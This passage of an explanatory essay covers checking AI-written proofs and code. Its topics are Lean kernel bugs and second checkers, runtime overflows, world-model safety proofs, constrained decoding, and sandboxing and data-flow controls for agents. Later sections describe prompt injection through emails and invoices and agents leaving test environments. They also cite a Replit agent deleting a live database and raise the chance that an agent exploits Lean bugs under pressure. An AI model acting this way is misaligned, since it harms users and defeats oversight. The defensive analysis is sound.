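Having a second program check the same proof is an obvious defence, but it can fail. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel by Chris Bailey, also accepted the Collatz disproof. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it took a field out of a record. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel skipped, so it passed both checks. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

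Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, suggests that keeping proofs for a second check is a burden and that the second check may fail too. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to one. An OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. However, these mistakes were found in a deliberate search, not through a false theorem that somebody was relying on.

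A second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's, as with human and AI reviewers. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had carried over that part of the design. Lean's release notes describe a later false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, but the developers believe lean4lean did not have that bug.

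It also matters where the checker runs. A few days before the Collatz affair, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel bug, which worked only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean developers note that such code already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. Comparator, the tool they recommend when a proof's author may be dishonest, was not exposed to this bug because it runs the kernel in a separate process. It also confirms that the submitted theorem is the one the user asked for. Its assumptions, listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, include that the sandbox is secure and that the Lean kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

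Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in a low-level function that cuts up text, not in the kernel's logic.

### A checker with its own proof

Proving that a kernel is correct would eliminate programming mistakes in it. In October 2026, Lean began to include con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and verified under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the verification as a proof that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of "false" as long as set theory is consistent. It checks Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

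This is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But the argument fails only if that particular proof exploits a bug in the official kernel, which is much less worrying than a bug that any submitted proof might exploit.

The compiler that builds con-leche could also have a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The two versions use different compilers and supporting libraries, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A single command now runs a proof through the official kernel and four others.

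When Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came out in November, people used con-leche to check it, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But models have become very good at finding such bugs, and pressure to finish a proof could lead an agent to use one.

The size of proofs is also becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one proof of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The present method of passing proofs to outside kernels can't handle proofs and libraries this large, so a second check may be hardest to get for the proofs that people are least able to read.

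### The compiler and the runtime

Once the kernel accepts the proof of a theorem, nothing more needs to be done. A program still has to run, which usually involves a compiler and a *runtime library* that handles basic jobs such as reserving memory.

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) tested these layers with lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. The program's main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and asked it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

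One was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Sizes on a 64-bit machine wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, much as 8,051 became 115 on the machine with eight binary digits. If a file claims that its contents take up 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the calculation is

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but has the program read the full size stated in the file. Anything beyond the reserved space overwrites other data. Attackers can sometimes use this error, called a *buffer overflow*, to take over a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, so it could affect any Lean program that read data this way, whatever its author had proved about it.

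The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which relied on the same kind of false size and crashed when it ran out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so this bug came from a gap in what the proofs covered.

Rust programs are similarly exposed to bugs in their standard library. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft researchers found memory errors there that code in Rust's supposedly safe subset could trigger. Lean's and Rust's libraries are still unlikely to share a bug, so the two versions of con-leche remain a good check on each other.

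### Bugs at the edges

Researchers had seen this pattern long before AI wrote proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that had been proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

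Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about a small part of the surrounding software, so the researchers built a testing kit for that part. The kit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. When testing of a verified program is limited, most of it should go to the code around the proof, such as lean-zip's archive reader.

### Proving the machine code

Developers can verify the compiler instead of trusting it. The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which translates C. Researchers who tested it in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. Developers can also avoid the ordinary compiler. The Lean developers describe a data-privacy tool, now used at Amazon, whose creators wrote a small translator for their verified code, so they have to trust the translator but not Lean's compiler.

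The most thorough option is to prove the property about the finished machine code, as the Anthropic–Theorem and Signal projects did. If the compiler has changed "more than $100" to "at least $100", the proof fails, because it is about the instructions that will run. The proof also fails if the mistake came from the model or from a person who edited the file.

The drawback is that the proof has to cover everything in the file, including any supporting libraries. Leip's program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux computers. Before the program itself starts, glibc compares some pieces of text with a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps, which is tuned for speed. A simpler library for RISC-V does the same job with 14 instructions and four jumps.

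### The operating system and the hardware

A proof about machine code still relies on a description of the processor and the operating system. Leip's proof assumes, among other things, that the computer has the same processor as the development machine, that the operating system doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main part begins. If one of the assumptions is false on a customer's computer, the proof doesn't apply there.

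A mistake in the processor description is worse, since it can affect every proof that uses the description. But people have to check the description only once for each type of processor, so it is worth checking carefully. They can also test it by running the same instructions on the description and on a real chip and comparing the results.

Such comparisons find only the effects that someone thought to compare. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks published in 2018, exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can work out secrets from them by timing its own reads. Coopersmith (2026), writing on a security mailing list, points out that formal proofs gave no protection, because processors "did things differently than our models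 of them assumed". The discount program could leak card numbers this way even if it always returned the right price.

### The link to the deployed file

Even a correct proof doesn't help if the shop runs a different file from the one the proof covers. Someone might complete the proof for version 12 but install version 13, or an intruder on the build server might add a few instructions after the proof is done.

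The usual protection is to rebuild the program from its source code on a clean, isolated machine, with fixed versions of every tool, and compare the result with the deployed file. A short fingerprint calculated from each file's contents shows whether they match. The comparison is simpler for a proof about machine code, which already refers to one exact sequence of bytes. The till can check the fingerprint before it runs the program.

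It is easy to forget to specify which version of Lean a proof needs. When Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, rechecked 26 Lean files behind claims on its pages, two no longer compiled under the current release. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version of Lean to use.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

How much of this a reader needs to check depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between proofs you wrote yourself, proofs by someone you trust, and proofs by someone who may be trying to trick you. Proofs by AI agents arguably belong in the last group, even if the agents have so far behaved well.

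Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, suggests four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The third question is separate from the second because code can compile with a placeholder where the proof should be, or with an extra axiom.

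Buzzard had to answer these questions in August 2026, when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first was easy, since the theorem fits on one line and Lean's mathematics library already contains a trusted version to compare it with. The second was much harder. He put the proof's 13.4 million lines in a sandbox, because unfamiliar AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's mathematics library does.

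To answer the third question, Buzzard ran comparator, which accepted the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and contains no placeholders, and that nanoda accepted it too.

The fourth question has no complete answer, because nobody can list undiscovered bugs. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard asked an AI agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. He concluded that a hidden exploit was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics the theorem needs. The agent could have missed a line, but the second kernel's result doesn't depend on the agent.

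Few readers will have the 500 gigabytes of memory needed to repeat the check, so most people who believe the result are relying on Buzzard and a handful of others. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He is right about most readers, but this authority is unusually easy to challenge, since anyone with access to a large enough computer can run the check again.

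In everyday cases, the first question may cause the most trouble. After Artificial Wasteland repaired its two broken files, six kernels accepted all 26 files. But 13 statements on its pages had claimed more than the files proved, and AI agents flagged another 20 possible mismatches.

### Proofs about the physical world

The programs so far run on machines that people designed to follow written rules. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

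- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish only that the chance of harm is below some limit.

Suppose an AI system runs the shop's cold store, and the yoghurt must stay below 8°C. In the world model, the store warms by at most half a degree a minute when the cooler is off and never warms when it is on. Once a minute, the system reads the thermometer and turns the cooler on if the temperature is 7°C or more.

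If the store starts below 7°C, it will stay below 7.5°C. When a reading is under 7°C, the temperature can rise by at most half a degree before the next one. When a reading is between 7°C and 7.5°C, the cooler is on and the temperature can't rise. "Below 7.5°C" is an invariant, like the one for the summing loop, and it satisfies the specification with half a degree to spare.

If someone props the door open on a hot day, the store warms by two degrees a minute and can go from 6.9°C to 8.9°C between readings. The yoghurt spoils even though the proof is still valid.

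Critics argue that no adequate world model exists for the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), stresses that proofs are about symbols and not about the world itself. To prove a new drug or DNA sequence harmless, someone would need a far more detailed model of the human body than any biologist has, and precise measurements of the people it might affect. For an AI system that talks to people, the proof would need a model of how they react to what it says, which seems even further off.

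Supporters reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious and allow for a range of possibilities without predicting everything, as long as the truth lies within that range. The cold store's model, for example, only sets an upper limit on how fast the temperature can rise. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much assurance they provide, from no model at all to models proved to follow from the laws of physics, so a project can begin with a modest one. A monitor can also compare the model with events as they happen. A rise of two degrees in a minute contradicts the cold store's model, so it could set off an alarm while there is still time to move the yoghurt.

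This answer works well for cold stores, and probably for power grids and some factories. It works less well for the critics' harder cases, because the more possibilities a model allows for, the less can be proved. If the model allows for a door that stays open all day, no controller can be proved to keep the store cold. Likewise, a model that covers every way people might respond to an AI system's advice would probably rule out any useful guarantee. The monitor is useful only if harm shows up early and someone can still reverse it.

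Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million to pursue the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The closest thing to success by late 2026 is in software. The Anthropic–Theorem and Signal proofs have all three parts of the proposal. The world model is a description of a processor and its surroundings. The proofs guarantee what particular programs will do, but don't cover the behaviour of the AI systems that wrote them.

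Proving is therefore no longer the main obstacle, and AI can presumably help write world models too. But a world model can contain errors that no proof kernel will detect, and the only way to find them is to compare the model with the world. That might take a summer of temperature readings for the cold store, and it takes years of trials for the effects of a drug, even if an AI can write the proof quickly.

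## Restricting what the model can produce

With tests, certificates and proofs, the model can write anything, and the result is checked afterwards. In *verification by construction*, the designer picks an output language that can't express a whole class of errors, so nobody has to look for them. For example, the short discount form suggested for the shop has no field for stock, so no reviewer needs to check whether the model changed the stock count.

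### From data formats to derived programs

The weakest useful restriction is to require a data format, such as JSON, a common text format with labelled fields. A *schema* states which fields must appear and what kind of value each one takes. A schema for the discount form can require the percentage to be a number no higher than 30. The shop's program then never receives "ten or so" or 90, but it may still receive 20 when the owner wanted 10.

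Type systems apply similar rules inside programs. Every value has a type, such as number or text, and every operation accepts only certain types, so a program can't divide a customer's name by two. *The Specification Spectrum* describes richer type systems, which can require that a number be greater than zero, or that two tables of numbers have compatible sizes before a program multiplies them. The compiler rejects a program that breaks such a rule.

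*Memory-safe* languages prevent faults like the one in libexpat, where a program wrote past the end of its allotted memory. In Rust, several parts of a program may read a piece of data at once, or one part may change it, but never both at the same time. Rust's compiler rejects, for example, a function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header and then uses the reference (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, *Generative Compilation*, 2026). Some of the protection in these languages applies only while the program runs. Java, for instance, checks each position in a list when the program uses it (Meijer, *Guardians of the Agents*).

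A designer can also create a small language for one purpose and try to make every program in it acceptable. Meijer's example is an email assistant that writes a plan from a fixed list of tools before it reads any email. The plan is to fetch the emails, summarize them, and return the summary. If an email contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, they can't add a step because the plan is already written. The user's request or a tool's description could still lead the model to include a harmful step, so Meijer has a verifier check the plan before it runs. Leaving the sending tool out of the language would remove the need for that particular check, but then the assistant couldn't send any email.

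The choice of tools also matters in less obvious ways. A model asked to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` may plan to delete `*.txt`, meaning every text file, because that plan is shorter. The plan satisfies a specification that requires only those two files to be gone. Meijer's remedy is to strengthen the specification by requiring all other files to stay. A designer could instead build a deletion tool that accepts only exact file names, so that the model couldn't delete every text file in one step.

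The strongest restriction is to derive the program from its specification in small steps that each preserve correctness. Suppose a customer qualifies for two discounts, *a* and *b*, and should get the larger. The specification requires the result *d* to be either *a* or *b*, with *d* ≥ *a* and *d* ≥ *b*.

1. Split the task into two cases, *a* ≥ *b* and *a* < *b*.
2. In the case *a* ≥ *b*, choose *d* = *a*. What remains to be shown is *a* ≥ *a* and *a* ≥ *b*, and both are true.
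3. In the case *a* < *b*, choose *d* = *b*. What remains is *b* ≥ *a* and *b* ≥ *b*, and both are true.

The finished program is "if *a* ≥ *b*, use *a*; otherwise use *b*". If the model had chosen *d* = *b* in step 2, it would have had to show that *b* ≥ *a*, which is false whenever *a* is larger, so the tool would have refused the step. *The Specification Spectrum* describes agents that work much like this inside proof assistants. They propose a small step, read what remains to be proved, and go back if the checker rejects the step. This method builds the program and its proof together, but somebody has to write the full specification first.

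### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token. Constrained decoding enforces the output language at each choice:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. A separate program finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted output.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
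5. It draws a token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step. The model may stop only when the text is a complete, permitted output.

Suppose the model has reached the percentage field in the discount form and gives "ten" a probability of 0.6, "10" a probability of 0.3 and "15" a probability of 0.1. The field must contain digits, so the probability of "ten" becomes zero. The other two probabilities add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for "10" and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for "15".

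In general, if *p*(*t* | *s*) is the model's probability for token *t* after the text *s*, the new probability is

*q*(*t* | *s*) = *p*(*t* | *s*) × *ok*(*s*, *t*) / Σ *p*(*u* | *s*) × *ok*(*s*, *u*)

where *ok*(*s*, *t*) is 1 if at least one permitted output begins with *s* followed by *t*, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all tokens *u*.

Prompt instructions and further training only change how likely a forbidden output is. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses that masking makes it impossible. But masking doesn't guarantee that the model will finish, or that a finished program will do the right thing. For example, a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets, each one permitted, until it reaches its length limit and the output is unusable. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, prevent this for simpler formats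 by also blocking any token that would leave too little room to finish.

The second step can take a lot of computation. *GRID* (2026), which describes masking for business database queries, notes that the naive method analyses the whole text so far for every candidate token at every step. Drawing a token first and checking only that one, then drawing again if it fails, gives the same probabilities with less computation. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that the first draw passed 99.4 percent of the time with the smallest model they tested. When they checked the whole vocabulary instead, every task ran past the five-minute limit.

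Either way, the software needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't reveal in full. Some of these companies offer constrained decoding themselves, mostly for JSON schemas.

### Why it is hard to know what can still be completed

For JSON, the program that finds permitted tokens needs to remember little more than which brackets and quotation marks are still open. Types are much harder. Suppose a model writing TypeScript, a popular language with types, has got as far as

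`parseInt(num`

This unfinished line can still become valid, even though `parseInt` requires text and `num` is a number, because the model can go on to write `num.toString()`, which turns the number into text. To decide whether the unfinished line is acceptable, the program has to search for a chain of operations that leads from a number to text. An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it checks only complete programs.

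Mündler and colleagues treat types as places on a map and operations as one-way roads between them, then search for a route. Some operations produce ever more complicated types, so the map is endless and a full search might never finish. Their method therefore ignores routes through very complicated types. As a result, it never lets the model into a dead end, but it forbids some correct programs.

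Richer properties make the search even harder. *ChopChop* (2025) introduced a general framework that lets users define their own rules about a program's meaning, and reduced the problem to checking whether any possible completion is a valid program. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver for that check, to stop a model from writing C programs that divide by zero, use variables before they have a value or follow pointers that lead nowhere. If the model writes `16 / num` without first ruling out zero, no later code can repair the program, so the solver must reject the line as the model writes it.

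About a quarter of the solver's checks ran past a five-second limit, mostly because of unfinished expressions. After `list[i`, for example, the solver has to consider every expression that begins with the letter i, but once the statement is complete, there is only one to consider. When a check timed out, Maghera and colleagues let the model continue and relied on a later check instead. If that check failed, their system couldn't go back to find the token that caused the failure. They conclude that checking after each statement is more practical than checking after each token.

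### What type constraints achieve

In Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript experiments, type errors caused 94 percent of compile errors and faulty syntax only 6 percent, so enforcing syntax alone would have helped little. They tested six models, with 2 to 34 billion weights, on two standard sets of short programming tasks. When the models wrote new functions, type constraints cut compile errors by 75 percent on one set and 52 percent on the other, but generation took about 40 to 50 percent longer.

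Correctness improved much less. In relative terms, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5 percent for new functions, 5 percent for translations from Python and 37 percent for repairs of code that didn't compile. The best model, for example, went from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on one set of new functions. Sometimes the constraint led a model to correct its code. One model wrote a loop that might end without returning anything, which the type rules forbid. The constraint made it add another statement, which was the correct one.

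The tool covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constrained decoding only to replace the failures. The hardest tasks therefore got a second attempt, which could account for some of the constrained method's gain.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the test with the same tool and models but left the constraint on throughout. The models wrote correct programs more often without the constraint in all 24 combinations of model, task set and randomness setting, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The best model solved 82.3 percent of one task set without the constraint and 72.3 percent with it.

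The constraint did harm because it blocked good code. Of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without the constraint, the tool would have rejected 982. One of them called the function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the tool doesn't. Under the constraint, the tool blocked the rest of the name after the model had written "is", so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers.

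Leaving even a trivial option out of the grammar can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a simple format for settings files, with a grammar that covers its whole syntax. The share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3 to 48.1 percent for the smallest model and stayed at 62.5 percent for the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Then they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before each equals sign. Every file can be written without that space, but the largest model's score fell to 1.9 percent, mostly because it ran out of time.

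Four of the researchers who built the original TypeScript tool have since tried a different approach for Rust, whose compiler is too large to rebuild as a token filter. Their system, generative compilation, fills the gaps in an unfinished program with placeholders and gives the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and starts again. Without feedback, 65.9 percent of the programs that seven recent models wrote for difficult tasks didn't compile. That fell to 20.7 percent with ordinary feedback on finished programs, and to 13.1 percent with generative compilation.

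Unlike the TypeScript tool, this system was designed by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues never to reject a partial program that the model could still complete. It therefore lets through some that can't be completed, and it can't guarantee that the final program compiles. In return, it works with commercial models and explains each error. The missing guarantee matters little to the user, because the compiler checks the finished program anyway.

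### How masking distorts the output

Masking can also change which permitted outputs the model favours. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The rules permit 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model gives every string the same probability, so each of the 17 permitted strings should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6 percent.

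At the first step both digits are permitted, and the model picks 0 half the time. After that, the mask forces it to write four more zeros, so the string 00000 comes up 50 percent of the time. The mask only accounts for whether a 0 *can* lead to a permitted string, not for how unlikely the model was to write one from there.

The correct method multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish a permitted output. For a first digit of 0 this is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, and for 1 it is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 1/17 and 16/17, as they should. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the same rule for the general case. But for a real model, calculating that chance would mean adding up all possible continuations, so researchers approximate it:

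- **Rejection sampling** lets the model write freely and discards outputs that break the rules. The probabilities come out exactly right, but under strict rules almost every attempt may fail.
- **Sequential Monte Carlo** develops several partial outputs side by side, and regularly drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. Dang and colleagues improve it with a simpler statistical model that estimates which partial outputs are likely to end well.
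- **A learned correction** predicts the chance of success from information that the masking software already has. Özgü and colleagues train theirs once for each grammar, on 1,000 free outputs. By a standard measure, its outputs were four to five times closer to the correct probabilities than those of plain masking, and it took at most 25 percent longer. A method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking.

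None of these corrections would fix the discount example. The model gave a ten percent discount a total probability of 0.9, split between two spellings, and gave fifteen percent 0.1. Masking one spelling raised fifteen to 0.25. All three corrections would leave it there, because they preserve the relative probabilities of the permitted texts without accounting for what the forbidden text meant. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that distortion is greatest where the model gives permitted tokens little probability, and proposes basing the constrained output on a draft. If the draft already gives the discount as ten percent, the model should be more likely to write "10" in the form.

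### A report from read-only queries

Suppose the manager who wanted last quarter's refunds gets a system in which the model can write only database queries of one form:

`SELECT` columns or totals `FROM` approved tables `WHERE` conditions

The approved tables contain refunds, orders and products. For the manager's question, the model might write:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM refunds
WHERE paid_on >= '2026-07-01' AND paid_on < '2026-10-01'
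```

The model can't delete or change a record, because the language has no command for it. It can't read the salaries table, because that name isn't on the list. Both limits hold even if the model misunderstands the request, or if a customer has typed "delete all refunds" into a comment field that the model reads.

The manager still has to trust the grammar and the software that enforces it. In some database systems, a query that begins with `SELECT` can create a new table or call a function that changes data. The designer should therefore list what the model may write, down to the individual functions, instead of starting from the full database language and removing dangerous words. A separate program can check the finished query against the same grammar in almost no time, which guards against bugs in the masking software. Using a read-only database account adds another limit while the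 query runs.

The report can still be wrong even if every query is read-only and uses approved tables. The model might select refunds by the date of sale instead of the date of payment, or miss a table that holds a third of the records. It might also count a refund twice when it combines tables. If a $60 refund belongs to an order with two products, matching refunds to products lists the refund once for each product, and the total includes $120.

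A stricter language would prevent some of these errors but answer fewer questions:

| What the model may produce | Errors it can't make | Errors it can still make |
|---|---|---|
| The name of one of ten reports that an accountant has checked | Changing data, reading salaries, adding up the wrong records within a report | Choosing the wrong report |
| Read-only queries over approved tables | Changing data, reading salaries | Wrong dates, missing records, double counting |
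| Any valid database command | Syntax errors | All of the above, including deleting the refunds |

With ten fixed reports, the manager can't ask which product had the most refunds in its first month on sale unless someone has prepared that report. Free queries let him ask, but he then needs another way to check the answer. A company could start with the fixed reports, allow free queries only for questions the reports don't cover, and label those answers as unchecked.

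The language also needs an output for questions that no query can answer. If the manager asks why refunds went up, a total from the refunds table won't explain it, but a model that can write only queries will write one anyway, much as the TypeScript model fell back on `isNaN`. The designer can avoid this by also allowing the output "no suitable query".

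## Running code and agents that have not been proved safe

The manager's report system is fairly safe to run because the model can only write queries that read data, not change it. But many useful jobs, such as paying suppliers or updating the stock count, require changing things. Someone who gives these jobs to an unproved program or agent can still limit the harm in advance by restricting what it can access and keeping a way to undo its actions.

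### Sandboxes

An ordinary program can't open a file or use the network by itself. It has to go through the operating system, which normally allows anything the person running the program could do. A sandbox allows only a shorter list of actions. If opening the customer database isn't on that list, the shop owner's discount program can't open it, whatever caused the attempt.

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the rest of the machine. A *container* gives a program its own view of the files and network but uses the same operating system core as everything else, so a fault in that core can let the program escape. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which leaves fewer ways to escape but uses more memory.

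Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, two had a sandbox on by default, three offered one as an option, and one had none. The two with a default sandbox could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. In 41 of the 290 reports of misused files, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs, such as building a project, and repeated offers to bypass the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. Others didn't protect the files inside them, which the agent needed for its work and could still delete.

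The software that enforces a sandbox can also have faults. Companies have reported agents leaving test environments. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident with OpenAI's agents as a reason for stronger controls.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the access its task needs. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at the user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of a *prompt injection*. A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an invoice.

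The worst case therefore follows from the list of permissions. Suppose the shop's bank lets the agent make at most three payments a day of up to $500 each, and the owner checks the account once a week. The most she can lose before she notices is

3 × $500 × 7 = $10,500

This limit holds for any model, as long as the bank enforces it and the agent can't change it.

Deciding what access a task needs is harder. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for running agents' actions. The system keeps passwords and access keys on the user's own device and releases only the relevant ones, so an agent emailing a lunch invitation gets the key to the user's email account but not to their bank account. It chooses the keys by searching the user's request for the names of services. This method is easy to understand, but a request that merely mentions the bank could release the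 bank's key too.

An agent's permissions also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 16 of 21 agent products let users limit what an agent can reach. But each click on "always allow" widens those limits, and nothing narrows them again. The paper describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. The agent's settings gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

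### Tracking where data came from

Limited permissions don't help when a task needs a permission that an attacker could misuse. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. *Data-flow tracking* lets the system treat the same action differently depending on the data that led to it. Software labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent produces gets the strictest combination of the labels on its inputs, and the software checks the labels before each action.

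In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarter's sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the people who may read its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

where ∩ means "the people in both groups". The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. The check doesn't require the software to understand the emails, and it works even though nobody is attacking.

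As of April 2026, none of the products that Wang and colleagues examined offered such labels to users. A month later, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version for developers. It treats unlabelled tools as trusted, so forgetting a label leaves a gap in the protection. Labels can also be lost when data is saved to a file. *Flowsh* (2026) prevents this with a command shell for agents that keeps labels on files from one session to the next.

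Labels can also spread too widely. After an agent reads one stranger's email, everything it writes for the rest of the session may count as untrusted, and the system blocks more and more useful actions. Gregory and colleagues simulated this *label creep* in groups of agents that share a task. Using more agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it, so someone eventually has to decide that a piece of data is safe enough to lose its label.

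### Checking a plan before it runs

Some violations are visible before the agent acts, so Meijer's email assistant has its plan checked before it runs. The same method works for payments.

Suppose the shop owner tells her agent to pay an emailed invoice from Hillside Honey. Her rule is that every payment must go to an account from her address book.

1. The model receives her request and a list of tools. It doesn't see the invoice.
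2. It writes a plan in a restricted language:

```
invoice = read_file("hillside-invoice.pdf")
account = extract(invoice, "account number")
amount = extract(invoice, "amount due")
pay(account, amount)
```

3. The checker traces the account in the last line back to its source. It comes from the invoice and not the address book, so the checker rejects the plan.
4. The model writes a new plan, in which the second line is `account = address_book("Hillside Honey")`.
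5. The new plan passes, and ordinary software runs it.

If a thief has changed the account number on the invoice, the money still goes to Hillside, and hidden instructions on the invoice can't add a step to the finished plan.

The amount still comes from the invoice, so the checker can't know in advance whether it will be $640 or $6,400. Meijer expects that some checks will still be needed when the plan runs. For example, the owner could have the software stop any payment above $1,000.

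Meijer's example is a rule that text from a user's inbox must not flow into a message to anyone outside the company. Existing code analysis tools can search a plan for any path that would break this rule. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) treats business rules as tables. A car dealer's table might list every permitted combination of car model and price. A plan passes only if every sale it could make is in the table, which a solver checks by searching for an exception. Such a rule would have blocked the sale when a customer talked a dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1. Rejecting a plan does little harm, because the AI can write another.

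### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also fixes the plan in advance but tracks the data while the plan runs. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design and the flaw in his proposal that it corrects.

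For the invoice, the planning model receives only the owner's request and writes the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the account number and the amount. The planning model never receives either value, so nothing on the invoice can influence the plan.

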